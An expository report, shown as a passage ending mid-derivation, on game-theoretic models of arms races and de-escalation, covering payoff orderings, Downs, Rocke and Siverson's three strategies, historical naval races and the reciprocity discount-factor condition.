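# Game-theoretic models of arms race de-escalation: how the underlying game shapes which policies work

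## What makes a rivalry an arms race, and which games can produce one?

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up their weapons in response to what their rivals have or may soon have. The political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1958 list of arms races included Britain and France from 1840 to 1866, Argentina and Chile from 1890 to 1902, and the United States and the Soviet Union from 1946. De-escalation is anything that slows, halts or reverses the build-up, from a cut in one navy's budget to a signed treaty. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since the Cold War, scholars have used it to ask why states that might both be better off with fewer weapons keep building them, and whether they would in fact be better off.

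Two rivals may build arms because each fears the other, because each hopes to get ahead, or because one or both prefer racing to mutual restraint. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) asked how well three remedies work against races driven by these different preferences. The remedies were unilateral action, in which a state changes its own forces regardless of how the rival responds; tacit bargaining, in which it tries to influence the rival through actions instead of diplomatic exchanges; and negotiation. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the same vocabulary to the competition to build advanced AI systems, and much of their debate is also about which game the competitors are playing.

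### Two states, two choices, four payoffs

In the simplest model, two states, A and B, each choose whether to arm or hold back without knowing the other's choice. There are four possible outcomes, and game theorists label a state's payoff in each with a letter: T (temptation) if it alone arms, R (reward) if both hold back, P (punishment) if both arm, and S (sucker) if it alone holds back.

Governments make arms decisions year by year and watch each other, whereas in a single-round game each side chooses once without seeing the other's choice. Downs and colleagues treat this as a question of how long a move lasts. If a state can respond to its rival within a week, the analyst should model each week as a separate game. This report covers the single round first because the rest of the analysis, including that of repeated games, builds on it.

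Oye points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, his introduction to the symposium in which the 1985 article appeared, that only the order of the payoffs matters in a single round. The tables below therefore rank each side's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and these numbers show only which outcomes a side prefers, not by how much.

A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a side better than the alternative, whatever the rival does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may not be good for either side.

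A side finds its best reply to each of its rival's choices by comparing its own payoffs. If the rival holds back, the side gets R by holding back too and T by arming. If the rival arms, the side gets S by holding back and P by arming. If the same choice is better in both cases, it is dominant.

### Five orderings

There are 24 ways to rank four payoffs without ties, and five of these rankings matter here. In each table, A's rank comes first and B's second, and bold marks the equilibria.

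The prisoner's dilemma has the ordering T > R > P > S.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | **2, 2** |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two suspects. Each does better by informing on the other, so both inform and get heavier sentences than if both had stayed silent. The same reasoning applies to weapons. If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. Arming is therefore the dominant choice for A and, since the table is symmetric, for B. Both arm and get 2, their second-worst outcome, although both would get 3 if they held back (the top left cell). A bare promise to disarm changes nothing in a single round, because each side would gain by breaking it.

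Deadlock has the ordering T > P > R > S. Compared with the prisoner's dilemma, R and P have changed places.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | **3, 3** |

Arming is again dominant and the equilibrium is again the bottom right cell, but here both sides prefer mutual arming to mutual restraint. A government may have this preference because it wants the weapons for use against a third state, or because its domestic politics reward building them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that pressure from a military-industrial complex can give arms a positive value in themselves. If that pressure were strong enough, it would raise P above R.

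In a stag hunt the ordering is R > T > P > S.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters who stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but one who runs after a rabbit lets the stag escape and leaves the others with nothing. Jervis translated the hunter's preferences into military terms. A state most prefers that everyone disarm, then that it alone be armed, then an arms competition, and least of all that it alone be disarmed. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, so neither choice is dominant and there are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual arming. Which one a side chooses depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. According to Jervis, a state in a stag hunt has only defensive reasons to arm, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it also has offensive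 ones.

Chicken has the ordering T > R > S > P.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| A arms | **4, 2** | 1, 1 |

Here two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves both crash. Mutual arming is the crash. A state with these preferences arms if it expects the rival to hold back and holds back if it expects the rival to arm, which is the stag hunt's pattern turned upside down. Both equilibria are lopsided, with one side armed and the other giving way. (If states may also choose by lottery, stag hunt and chicken each have one more equilibrium, whose odds depend on the size of the payoffs and not just on their order.)

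Last comes harmony, R > T > S > P.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | **4, 4** | 2, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is dominant, and both sides get their best outcome without needing trust or treaties. Sources differ on the name. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, calls this ordering Concord or No Conflict and keeps "Harmony" for R > S > T > P, as does *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025). Oye's harmony also puts S above T. The difference matters little for arms races, because in all these versions a side does best by holding back whatever the other does.

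### How one game becomes another

Single swaps of adjacent payoffs link the five games. Swapping the top two payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, T and R, turns it into a stag hunt; swapping the bottom two, P and S, turns it into chicken; and swapping the middle two, R and P, turns it into deadlock. Harmony is one swap from chicken (T and R) and one from stag hunt (P and S). *Names for Games* (Bruns, 2015) works from a map by Robinson and Goforth that arranges all two-by-two games so that neighbours are one swap apart. A later paper by Bruns uses the map as a guide to changing incentives. For instance, sanctions that make defection yield less than mutual cooperation turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

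A hypothetical example shows how a policy might do this or fail to. Suppose both sides have the payoffs T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose sanctions or a rise in the price of steel make arming more expensive for both.

- An extra cost of 1 gives T = 9, R = 6, P = 1, S = 0. The order is the same and so is the outcome.
- An extra cost of 3 gives T = 7, R = 6, S = 0, P = −1. This is chicken.
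- An extra cost of 5 gives R = 6, T = 5, S = 0, P = −3. This is harmony.

If the penalty of 5 falls only on a state that arms while its rival holds back, T drops to 5 and P stays at 2. The game becomes a stag hunt, where mutual restraint is an equilibrium but mutual arming remains one too. A measure can therefore hurt both states without changing what either does, and two equally severe measures can produce different games.

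Unlike the other swaps, swapping R and P leaves each side's best replies unchanged. Those replies depend on how R compares with T and how P compares with S, and neither comparison changes as long as T ranks highest and S lowest. A prisoner's dilemma can therefore become deadlock, for example because a new government values its missile programme for its own sake, without any observable change in what either state builds.

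### The condition for a race

Downs and Rocke wrote in a footnote to *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987) that an arms race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to unilateral reduction. In this report's notation, that means P > S for both sides.

In an arms race, both sides keep arming. If either side would rather stop alone than carry on (S > P), it will stop and the race will end, so mutual arming is not an equilibrium in the model. Mutual arming is an equilibrium when P > S for both sides.

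| Game | Ordering | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to arming | P > S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Arm | Arm | Yes |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Arm | Arm | Yes |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Hold back | Arm | Yes |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Arm | Hold back | No |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Hold back | Hold back | No |

Three of the five games pass. The test is loose, since half of the 24 possible orderings have P above S, and Downs and Rocke concluded that a wide variety of games could lie behind a given race. Passing the test does not make a race certain, because two states in a stag hunt pass it and may still both hold back.

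Officials often disagree about how low S is. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. The two sides could have agreed on how bad an arms race would be and still disagreed about whether to enter one.

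Chicken is familiar from writing about nuclear confrontation, but Downs and colleagues do not include it among the arms races in their 1985 article. They explain in a footnote that it violates their condition and is "highly unstable". This makes it a poor model of a race, which they understand as continual defection (that is, arming round after round). The payoffs in chicken support this. When both states arm, either does better by stopping, and when both hold back, either does better by arming. The only stable outcomes are those in which one state arms and the other yields. Downs and colleagues add that they took some of their game names from earlier work on international crises, which are short and so needed a different selection of games.

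Lichbach (1990) draws the line differently in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, counting chicken as one of four kinds of arms rivalry, alongside the prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and stag hunt. Much of this difference is over words, since a contest in which one side builds and the other gives way is a rivalry but hardly a race. Lichbach's results matter more because they cast doubt on choosing a game by intuition. He took the utility functions behind Lewis Richardson's older models, in which each state adjusts its arms to the other's level, and asked which games they could generate. Neither of his two specific versions could produce the stag hunt's outcome, and one was compatible only with the outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. A payoff ordering therefore implies a claim about what weapons do for the state that owns them, and some standard accounts of that do not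 lead to all four games.

Downs and colleagues also note that some of the games they rule out can lead to arms races when states lack perfect information. In chicken, if each state wrongly believes that the other is about to give way, both arm and end up with the outcome that is worst for both. They may stay there for some time if each reads the other's persistence as a last bluff. In harmony, a state holds back whatever it believes about its rival, so a mistaken belief about the rival's next move cannot start a race. A race would need some other cause, such as a navy that builds without its government's consent.

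### Each side has its own ordering

The games so far have given both states the same preferences, but rivals' preferences can differ. Downs and colleagues analyzed each state separately, using names such as "prisoner's dilemma" for a single state's preference pattern and leaving the full games to be assembled from pairs of patterns. Downs and Rocke likewise observed that each participant in a race may be playing a different game. In most possible two-by-two games, the two players have different preferences. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) counts 78 distinct games without ties, of which only 12 are symmetric. These are logical possibilities, not historical cases, but the count offers no support for assuming that a rival's preferences mirror one's own.

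In a hypothetical rivalry, state A has prisoner's dilemma preferences (T > R > P > S) and state B has deadlock preferences (T > P > R > S).

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | **2, 3** |

Arming is dominant for both, so both arm. A gets its second-worst outcome and would prefer mutual restraint, which would raise it from 2 to 3 but lower B from 3 to 2. The two ranks add up to 5 in every cell, so any move between cells that helps one side hurts the other. Bruns's table of games lists this pairing as Total Conflict. Oye points out that if even one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, no agreement to cooperate can benefit both. Better inspection arrangements would not win B over, because B prefers mutual arming even if it can trust A to comply. To interest B, A would have to change B's payoffs by offering something outside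 the game, such as territory or trade.

If B instead has stag hunt preferences, both states still arm. A arms whatever B does, B arms in response, and each gets a payoff of 2. But mutual restraint would now give A a 3 and B a 4, so both have a reason to negotiate.

If B instead has chicken preferences, there is no race. A arms, and B holds back because arming too would bring its worst outcome, while holding back brings its second-worst. A race therefore requires P > S for both sides.

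### One build-up, several explanations

An outside observer who sees two states arming year after year can infer little about their preferences. If each state has one of the three orderings that pass the test, there are nine possible pairings of A's preferences with B's, and mutual arming is an equilibrium in all nine. It is the only equilibrium in eight of them, the exception being stag hunt preferences on both sides. But both states would gain by stopping together in only four of the nine, those in which neither has deadlock preferences. This does not mean the chance that both would gain is four in nine, because the pairings need not be equally likely.

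Oye, repeating a warning from Harrison Wagner, advises analysts who observe conflict to consider deadlock before asking why two states failed to realise a common interest that may not exist. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) gives a reason not to assume deadlock too quickly. In its model, each side knows its own preferences but not its rival's. Almost certainly, both sides' first choice is that neither arms, but each has a small chance of being a type that arms regardless. Under some conditions, that small chance makes a race certain. A long build-up is therefore consistent with two states that both want to race and with two that very probably do not.

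The difference matters when A visibly and credibly holds back. A rival with stag hunt preferences also holds back, because it prefers R to T. A rival with prisoner's dilemma or deadlock preferences arms and gets its best outcome at A's expense, at least if A has no later round in which to respond.

Documents do not always show which kind of rival a state faces, or even what the state itself wants. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared three outcomes. A British line alone would bring a considerable defensive advantage (T), lines on both sides would leave Britain no better off after spending a good deal of money (P), and a Russian line alone would leave it much worse off (S). He concluded in favour of building. As Jervis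 remarks, the memorandum does not mention the possibility that neither side might build (R). The ranking T > P > S is common to prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and stag hunt, which differ in where R falls. Nicholson's complaint about wasted money suggests that he would have put R above P, which would rule out deadlock, but we cannot tell whether he would also have put it above T.

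## What did Downs, Rocke and Siverson find about three ways to slow a race?

A government that wants to slow an arms race must choose a policy without being sure what kind of rival it faces. Downs, Rocke and Siverson examined how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation work under each pattern of preferences, and how four kinds of uncertainty complicate the choice. Oye, introducing the article, says they identified the conditions under which each strategy is likely to work. These conditions concern the payoffs, "recognition" (whether a state can tell what its rival has done) and "control" (whether it can carry out its own policy).

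The examples come from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war. The article reproduces Huntington's list of eight. Besides the three already named, it includes France and Germany (1874–1894), Britain against France and Russia (1884–1904), Britain and Germany (1898–1912), Britain and the United States (1916–1930), and Japan and the United States (1916–1922). The historian Paul Kennedy, who considered only the major powers, accepted all eight except Argentina and Chile, with slightly different dates.

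Researchers disagreed at the time about whether arms races lead to war. Downs and colleagues cite Michael Wallace, who found a very close connection, and a later analysis by Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama, which they think casts very serious doubt on that connection. Leaving out the races that ended in war lets them study how a race slows down without first settling that dispute. But this selection cannot show whether a strategy makes war less likely, because it omits the cases in which the strategy failed worst. The selection also depends on how the races are dated. Britain and Germany are on the list because Huntington ends their race in 1912, two years before they fought.

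Below, A is the state that wants to slow the race and B is the rival it is trying to influence. Studying one side's preferences at a time keeps the analysis manageable. With three patterns of preference and three strategies, it gives nine cases to consider, whereas pairing each of A's possible preferences with each of B's would give 27.

### Unilateral action

The simplest unilateral step is for A to stop building. Of the three kinds of rival, only one with stag hunt preferences will stop too, and only if it sees that A has stopped and believes A's restraint will last.

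A can also change B's payoffs by buying different kinds of weapons, an idea Oye takes from Jervis. If A buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, A gains less from a surprise attack, and B has less to fear from being the only one to hold back. Strong defences also reduce what B could gain by attacking.

Suppose B has the payoffs T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, a prisoner's dilemma, and that "arming" means building weapons for attack. A fortifies its border, which cuts B's T to 5. B now ranks R above T, as in a stag hunt. A also scraps the transport ships it would need for an invasion, which raises B's S to 3. B's ordering is now R > T > S > P, as in a harmony game, so B does not arm, whatever A does.

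If B instead has deadlock preferences, with T = 10, P = 6, R = 2 and S = 0, the same two measures lower T to 5 and raise S to 3, but B still arms. If A holds back, B gets 5 by arming and 2 by holding back; if A arms, B gets 6 by arming and 3 by holding back. A would have to change the payoffs much more to alter B's choice, because B's reason for arming has little to do with what A might do to it. B needs the least persuasion when it has stag hunt preferences, because fear is then its only reason to arm and scrapping the transports removes that fear.

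Downs and colleagues quote a nineteenth-century example of this kind of reassurance. After the London Conference on the future of Belgium, the British foreign minister, Palmerston, wrote that the settlement had in effect abolished the Belgian fortresses as points of attack on France, along the frontier that was closest to Paris and had the least natural protection. He argued that Britain had voluntarily restricted itself and that France ought to see this as proof of the other powers' peaceful intentions. The settlement raised France's S. Several governments agreed to it, so it was not purely unilateral, but the reassurance came from what Britain and its partners gave up and did not depend on a French concession in return.

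Such steps can be risky. Oye warns that a state that limits its own gains from exploitation may make itself easier to exploit. A government that stations troops on an ally's exposed frontier makes its promise to fight more credible, but it also has more to lose if the ally lets it down. Oye also points to a dispute over nuclear targeting. Paul Nitze, Colin Gray and others assumed that missiles would be fired at missiles. If so, a country that gives up its ability to hit the other side's missiles becomes more vulnerable. Whether a weapon counts as reassuring therefore depends on how one expects the next war to be fought.

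Even a purely defensive measure may fail to reduce the number of weapons on the other side. Downs and colleagues work through this in a footnote, using the economist's idea of price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the amount bought when the price rises by one per cent. The rival in their example wants what weapons can do, such as destroy a given set of targets, and they call a fixed amount of this a "weapon effectiveness unit". Suppose A's new defences make each of B's weapons about 10% less effective. There are two consequences:

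- each unit of effectiveness costs B about 10% more, so B will probably buy fewer units;
- each unit now takes about 10% more weapons to supply.

Whether B ends up with more weapons depends on which effect is larger. If the elasticity is −1, B buys about 10% fewer units, each of which needs 10% more weapons, and the total does not change. B builds more weapons if demand is less sensitive to price than that, and fewer if it is more sensitive.

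Suppose B starts with 100 weapons supplying 100 units, and the number of weapons needed per unit rises from 1 to 1.1. With a constant elasticity *e*, B then buys 100 × 1.1^*e* units, which requires 1.1 times that many weapons.

| Elasticity | Units of effectiveness | Weapons built |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 95.3 | 104.9 |
| −1 | 90.9 | 100 |
| −1.5 | 86.7 | 95.3 |

In all three rows B can do less damage than before, even in the row where it builds more weapons. A government that judged its defences by counting enemy missiles might conclude that the defences had made it less safe when they had made it safer. The extreme case is a rival whose demand does not respond to price, for instance because its doctrine requires the ability to destroy a fixed list of cities. It builds 110 weapons to keep its 100 units and is as dangerous as before, but both sides have spent more.

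The middle row describes a rival with a fixed budget, which buys the same number of weapons however effective they are. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled Frederic Scherer's challenge to the common view that a nation should weigh its own costs against those it imposes on its enemy. Scherer objected that this assumed the enemy had a fixed amount to spend on defence, which recent history did not support. Schelling set out to defend the principle but found it less simple than he had thought. Downs and colleagues' example gives one reason for caution, since the order of B's payoffs does not reveal its elasticity, and two rivals with the same preferences over arming and restraint could therefore respond to the same defences in opposite ways.

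### Tacit bargaining

The usual form of tacit bargaining is reciprocity, in which A holds back as long as B does and arms when B arms. For this to work, both sides have to expect to meet again under similar conditions. Oye thinks military budgets come close to meeting this condition because each government's choices stay much the same from year to year, whereas a surprise attack can change everything that follows. Leaders also have to care about the future, and one in a final term may discount it heavily.

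When B has prisoner's dilemma preferences, reciprocity penalizes B for taking advantage of A's restraint, whereas unconditional restraint does not. If B arms while A holds back, B gains the difference between T and R once, then loses the difference between R and P in every later round in which A arms in reply. Oye concludes that repetition improves the prospects for cooperation here, and that they improve further when the gain from mutual restraint is large and the gain from exploitation is small.

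In a stag hunt, B does not want to take advantage of A, so the threat matters less. A has to convince B that A is reliable. Oye compares this to a permanent group of hunters, in which anyone who deserts once loses something because the others will be slower to trust him on the next hunt. A state that has held back for several years and matched its rival's cuts is in a better position than one that has only announced good intentions.

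In deadlock, A gains no leverage by threatening to answer arming with arming, because B would choose that outcome anyway. A might instead try to make the race so expensive that B comes to prefer mutual restraint. For example, if a rapid American build-up reduced a rival's P from 6 to 1 while R stayed at 2, the rival would move from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma, and reciprocity or negotiation could then work. The same build-up would be a bad mistake against a stag hunt rival because it would confirm the fear driving the race.

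Following Schelling and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, Oye recommends dividing a large reduction into small instalments, so that neither side risks much at any one step. He also observes that governments find it easier to win domestic support for a fixed policy than for one that changes with the rival's conduct. Arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even in response to a concession. Downs and colleagues cite Russell Leng's 1984 work as evidence that tactics based on reciprocity had been effective in Soviet–American relations. This evidence concerns only one pair of states, whose preferences scholars continued to dispute.

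### Negotiation

Negotiators can define what counts as arming, arrange inspections, set a timetable, and bring other issues into the bargain, all of which are hard to do through silent signals. Oye notes that the main aim of talks is often to get better information about the other side's conduct. Making an agreement public also gives each side more to lose by breaking it.

If B has deadlock preferences, it may attend talks to keep up appearances or to divide A from its allies, but it still gains nothing from a treaty confined to arms. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, interprets the American position in the 1955 talks this way. Oye mentions one approach that does not rely on compensation, which is trying to change what the other side believes about its own interests. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, American negotiators tried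 to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that both sides are safer when neither can escape retaliation.

If both sides have prisoner's dilemma preferences, both can gain from a treaty, but each will still be tempted to break it, so the treaty has to make cheating visible soon enough for the other side to respond. An agreement needs less enforcement if both have stag hunt preferences, because neither side gains by breaking it while it trusts the other to comply. The agreement could still fail if either side doubts that the other will comply.

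Two of the races that Downs and colleagues studied ended, at least for a time, in treaties. One was between Argentina and Chile, which disagreed about where their border ran through the southern Andes. An 1881 treaty had placed it along the highest peaks that divide the waters, but in Patagonia the highest peaks are often far from the watershed. During the 1890s both governments bought modern warships from European yards, and they came close to war in 1898 and again at the end of 1901, when each was ordering two more large ships. Downs and colleagues' source for this race is Robert Burr's history of Chilean diplomacy, *By Reason or Force*.

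In May 1902, with British mediation, Argentina and Chile signed a group of agreements called the Pacts of May. They agreed to submit disputes to arbitration, and the British king, Edward VII, settled the border that November. Argentina declared that it would stay out of Chile's quarrels with Peru and Bolivia. Both countries gave up the warships they had under construction, agreed to make their fleets roughly equal, and promised that for five years neither would enlarge its fleet without eighteen months' notice. Britain later bought the two Chilean ships, and Japan bought the two Argentine ones.

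Much of this bargain dealt with issues other than the arms race. Each side wanted a stronger navy because of the border and Pacific disputes, so settling them changed the payoffs, while the naval agreement removed the weapons. The notice rule reduced the temptation to cheat. A state that must announce a new battleship eighteen months ahead gives its rival time to order one too, so it is unlikely to enjoy T for long. Verification was also easy, because neither country could build such ships at home and a battleship on a foreign slipway is hard to hide. However, both treasuries were under strain, so it is unclear how much the treaty added to the restraint that lack of money would have caused anyway. The restraint did not last. Brazil ordered dreadnoughts, a new and much more powerful type of battleship, in 1907, and Argentina and then Chile followed.

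The interwar naval treaties were a larger undertaking, and Downs and colleagues draw on Harold and Margaret Sprout and on Robert Hoover to discuss them. In 1916 the United States began a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Japan adopted a plan for eight of each, and Britain, deep in debt after the First World War, prepared to build again. When the Washington Conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, named more than sixty ships for the three navies to scrap or cancel, starting with his own country's. The treaty signed the following February fixed the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3 and stopped most new construction of them for ten years.

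Hughes had the American building programme to trade. The United States could afford to outbuild Britain and Japan, so both would have had to spend heavily to keep racing and would probably still have fallen behind. The programme had therefore lowered P, their payoff from a continued race. The United States had its own reason to prefer a treaty, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the programme. If all three governments ranked mutual restraint (R) above P by 1921, negotiation could succeed, whereas it would have failed with a government determined to keep building.

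The treaty also shows how much depends on the definition of arming. It limited the size and guns of individual cruisers but not their number, and the navies began to compete in cruisers. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, but a treaty signed in London in 1930 set limits for the three main powers. Both treaties depended on Japan continuing to want them. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain and the United States knew Japan was leaving, but better verification could not have preserved an agreement that Japan no longer preferred to building more warships.

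### Games against strategies

The table gives the expected effect of each strategy on a rival with each set of preferences. Unmarked entries restate Oye's arguments. A dagger (†) marks an inference from the payoffs. The double dagger (‡) marks the point about defences that Downs and colleagues make in their footnote without tying it to any one game.

| B's preferences | Unilateral action by A | Tacit bargaining | Negotiation |
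|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | B exploits restraint.† Better defences may raise or lower the number of weapons it builds.‡ | The threat to arm in reply has no force.† A costly build-up might change B's preferences.† | No deal on arms alone benefits both. Linking other issues may change the payoffs. |
| Prisoner's dilemma | B exploits restraint.† Defensive weapons can move the game towards a stag hunt. Better defences may raise or lower the number of weapons B builds.‡ | Reciprocity can sustain restraint if the game continues and each side can see what the other does. | A deal can benefit both. It has to make cheating visible and costly.† |
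| Stag hunt | B follows restraint that it sees and believes.† Defensive weapons reduce its fear. | Reciprocity and a record of reliability build confidence. | A deal can benefit both, and neither gains by breaking it while trust lasts.† |

A government unsure of its rival's preferences might look for the strategy that does the least harm if its guess is wrong. Unconditional restraint does little harm against a stag hunt rival but much more against the other two. Reciprocity is less dangerous because a state that answers arming with arming suffers S for only one round. How bad that round would be depends on how long it lasts and how quickly the rival could turn a lead into a permanent advantage.

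### Four sources of uncertainty

So far, each side has known what its rival wants, seen what its rival does, and been able to carry out its own decisions. The article describes four sources of uncertainty, each of which removes part of this knowledge or control: strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control.

Stag hunt preferences show most clearly how a race that neither side wants can start. Let both states have R = 6, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, and let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. A expects 6*q* from holding back and 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from arming, so holding back is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. Anything that pushes A's estimate below that level makes A arm, even if B was about to hold back, and B will then arm in reply.

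Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately giving a false picture of one's forces or aims. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack or win concessions. Downs and colleagues cite Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush's study of Soviet policy, which covers the best-known modern case. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of an advantage in long-range missiles that it did not have. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of these missiles within a few years, but by September 1961, using satellite photographs, it estimated that there were only 10 to 25 launchers. By then the bluff had helped lead the United States to commit itself to a large missile force, which the Soviet Union then had to match.

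Misrepresentation can also ruin negotiations. A state that would gladly accept mutual restraint may pretend to be indifferent to get better terms, and its rival may mistake this for deadlock and give up. At the Washington conference, the Japanese delegates asked for tonnage equal to 70% of America's. American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60%, which is what it got. Without that information, Hughes might have had to choose between conceding the point and risking the talks.

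Even when its rival hides nothing, a state may overestimate the rival's forces or fail to notice that it has stopped building. A rival whose restraint goes unnoticed gets nothing for it and has little reason to continue. Oye points out that if a government cannot reliably detect cheating, its threat of reprisal loses force, and reciprocity no longer protects it in a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that would have kept to an agreement under close inspection may then both break it.

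Problems of interpretation arise when a state sees what its rival has done but misinterprets it. One cause is that the two sides have different standards. In Oye's example, Washington and Moscow had markedly different ideas of what counted as a violation of the Basic Principles Agreement, part of the Soviet–American détente of the 1970s. Another cause is that an observer has already decided what the rival is like. Downs and colleagues cite Ole Holsti's finding that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, tended to explain conciliatory Soviet acts as signs of weakness, so they gave him no reason to think better of Soviet intentions. When Moscow announced a large cut in its army in 1956, Dulles remarked that he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs. Even accurate information about A's restraint does not change *q* when the observer reasons this way.

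Problems of control arise within the state whose conduct its rival is judging, when the government decides to hold back but its armed forces, arms makers or allies carry on. Downs and colleagues cite Graham Allison's account of the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, in which President Kennedy had wanted them removed before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and found during the crisis that they were still there. They add that newer research by Barton Bernstein challenged this account. Whatever Kennedy had ordered, Soviet leaders could see the missiles but not any decision to remove them. A rival that practises reciprocity will respond to the weapons it sees. According to Oye, the article uses a simple simulation to test how sensitive tit-for-tat is to errors of recognition and control.

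The naval rivalry between Britain and France involved several of these problems. Downs and colleagues study it using the political writings of Richard Cobden, a British free-trade campaigner and member of parliament, and F. W. Hirst's *The Six Panics* (1913), which extends Cobden's account to later scares. Cobden's *The Three Panics* (1862) describes three occasions when the British public and its leaders became convinced that France was preparing to invade.

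In the first panic, a letter by the Duke of Wellington on the weakness of the coastal defences reached the newspapers in January 1848, when steamships had already made the Channel easier to cross. The government proposed raising income tax, partly to pay for more arms, but dropped the increase within weeks, after protests at home and a revolution in Paris that removed the French king. The second panic followed Louis-Napoleon's seizure of power in December 1851. Britain re-formed its militia, but by 1854 the two countries were fighting Russia as allies. The third began in 1859, the year France launched the *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad warship. Britain built a larger ironclad, the *Warrior*, in response, and in 1860 Palmerston, by then prime minister, asked parliament for £9 million for fortifications.

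Cobden compared the two countries' naval spending and numbers of seamen and argued that the alleged French build-up had not taken place. If he was right, the panics arose because British ministers counted ships that did not exist or were not ready, and mistook France's adoption of steam and armour, which every navy would have to adopt, for preparations to invade. They responded each time by arming unilaterally. If France had stag hunt preferences, this would have made matters worse, since French ministers could read British forts and ironclads in the same way.

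But Cobden had taken a side in the argument. He had negotiated the commercial treaty that Britain and France signed in January 1860, and he wanted the two governments to agree on limits to their fleets. His figures could show that Britain had overestimated French strength, but not what France would have done if Britain had built less. The *Gloire* was also a real threat to a wooden navy. The treaty gave both countries a larger stake in peace, yet Palmerston asked for the money for the forts only six months after it was signed.

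## When can reciprocity stop a prisoner's dilemma race?

Reciprocity restrains a rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences only if the rival expects to lose more later than it gains by arming now. The examples below use the payoffs from Axelrod's computer tournaments for both sides: T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

### One round, or a known number of rounds

In a single round, arming is the dominant choice for both sides. A contract would solve the problem if a court could punish whoever broke it, but no court has that power over rival states.

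Letting one side move first does not help either. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The one whose corn ripens second would have to help first, and he expects nothing in return once his neighbour's harvest is in. He refuses, and both lose their crops. Letting one side move first does solve a stag hunt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, because the second side will disarm if the first does.

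When the game is repeated, A can threaten to arm next year if B arms this year. But this threat fails, at least in theory, if both sides know how many rounds there will be. Suppose two states have a ten-year treaty and expect no dealings afterwards. In year ten, neither can be punished later, so both arm. Both can foresee this in year nine, and since the other side will arm in year ten regardless, neither gains anything by holding back in year nine. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier year, so both arm from the start.

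In practice, people usually cooperate until the last few rounds of a long game of fixed length, and a slight doubt about whether the other side will follow the argument can make cooperation rational. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated how strategies spread in games of known length. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors eventually wiped it out. Oye thinks the problem has limited importance in international relations because governments generally do not know which round will be the last. Treaties with an expiry date are closer to the textbook case, although the parties can renew them.

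### How much the future has to matter

The discount factor *d* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a side gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It can reflect impatience, the chance that the game will end, or both. A payoff two rounds away has weight *d*², and so on.

Suppose A holds back until B first arms and then arms for ever. If B always holds back, its payoffs are worth

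R + *d*R + *d*²R + … = R/(1 − *d*).

If B arms, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). B does at least as well by holding back when

R/(1 − *d*) ≥ T + *d*P/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

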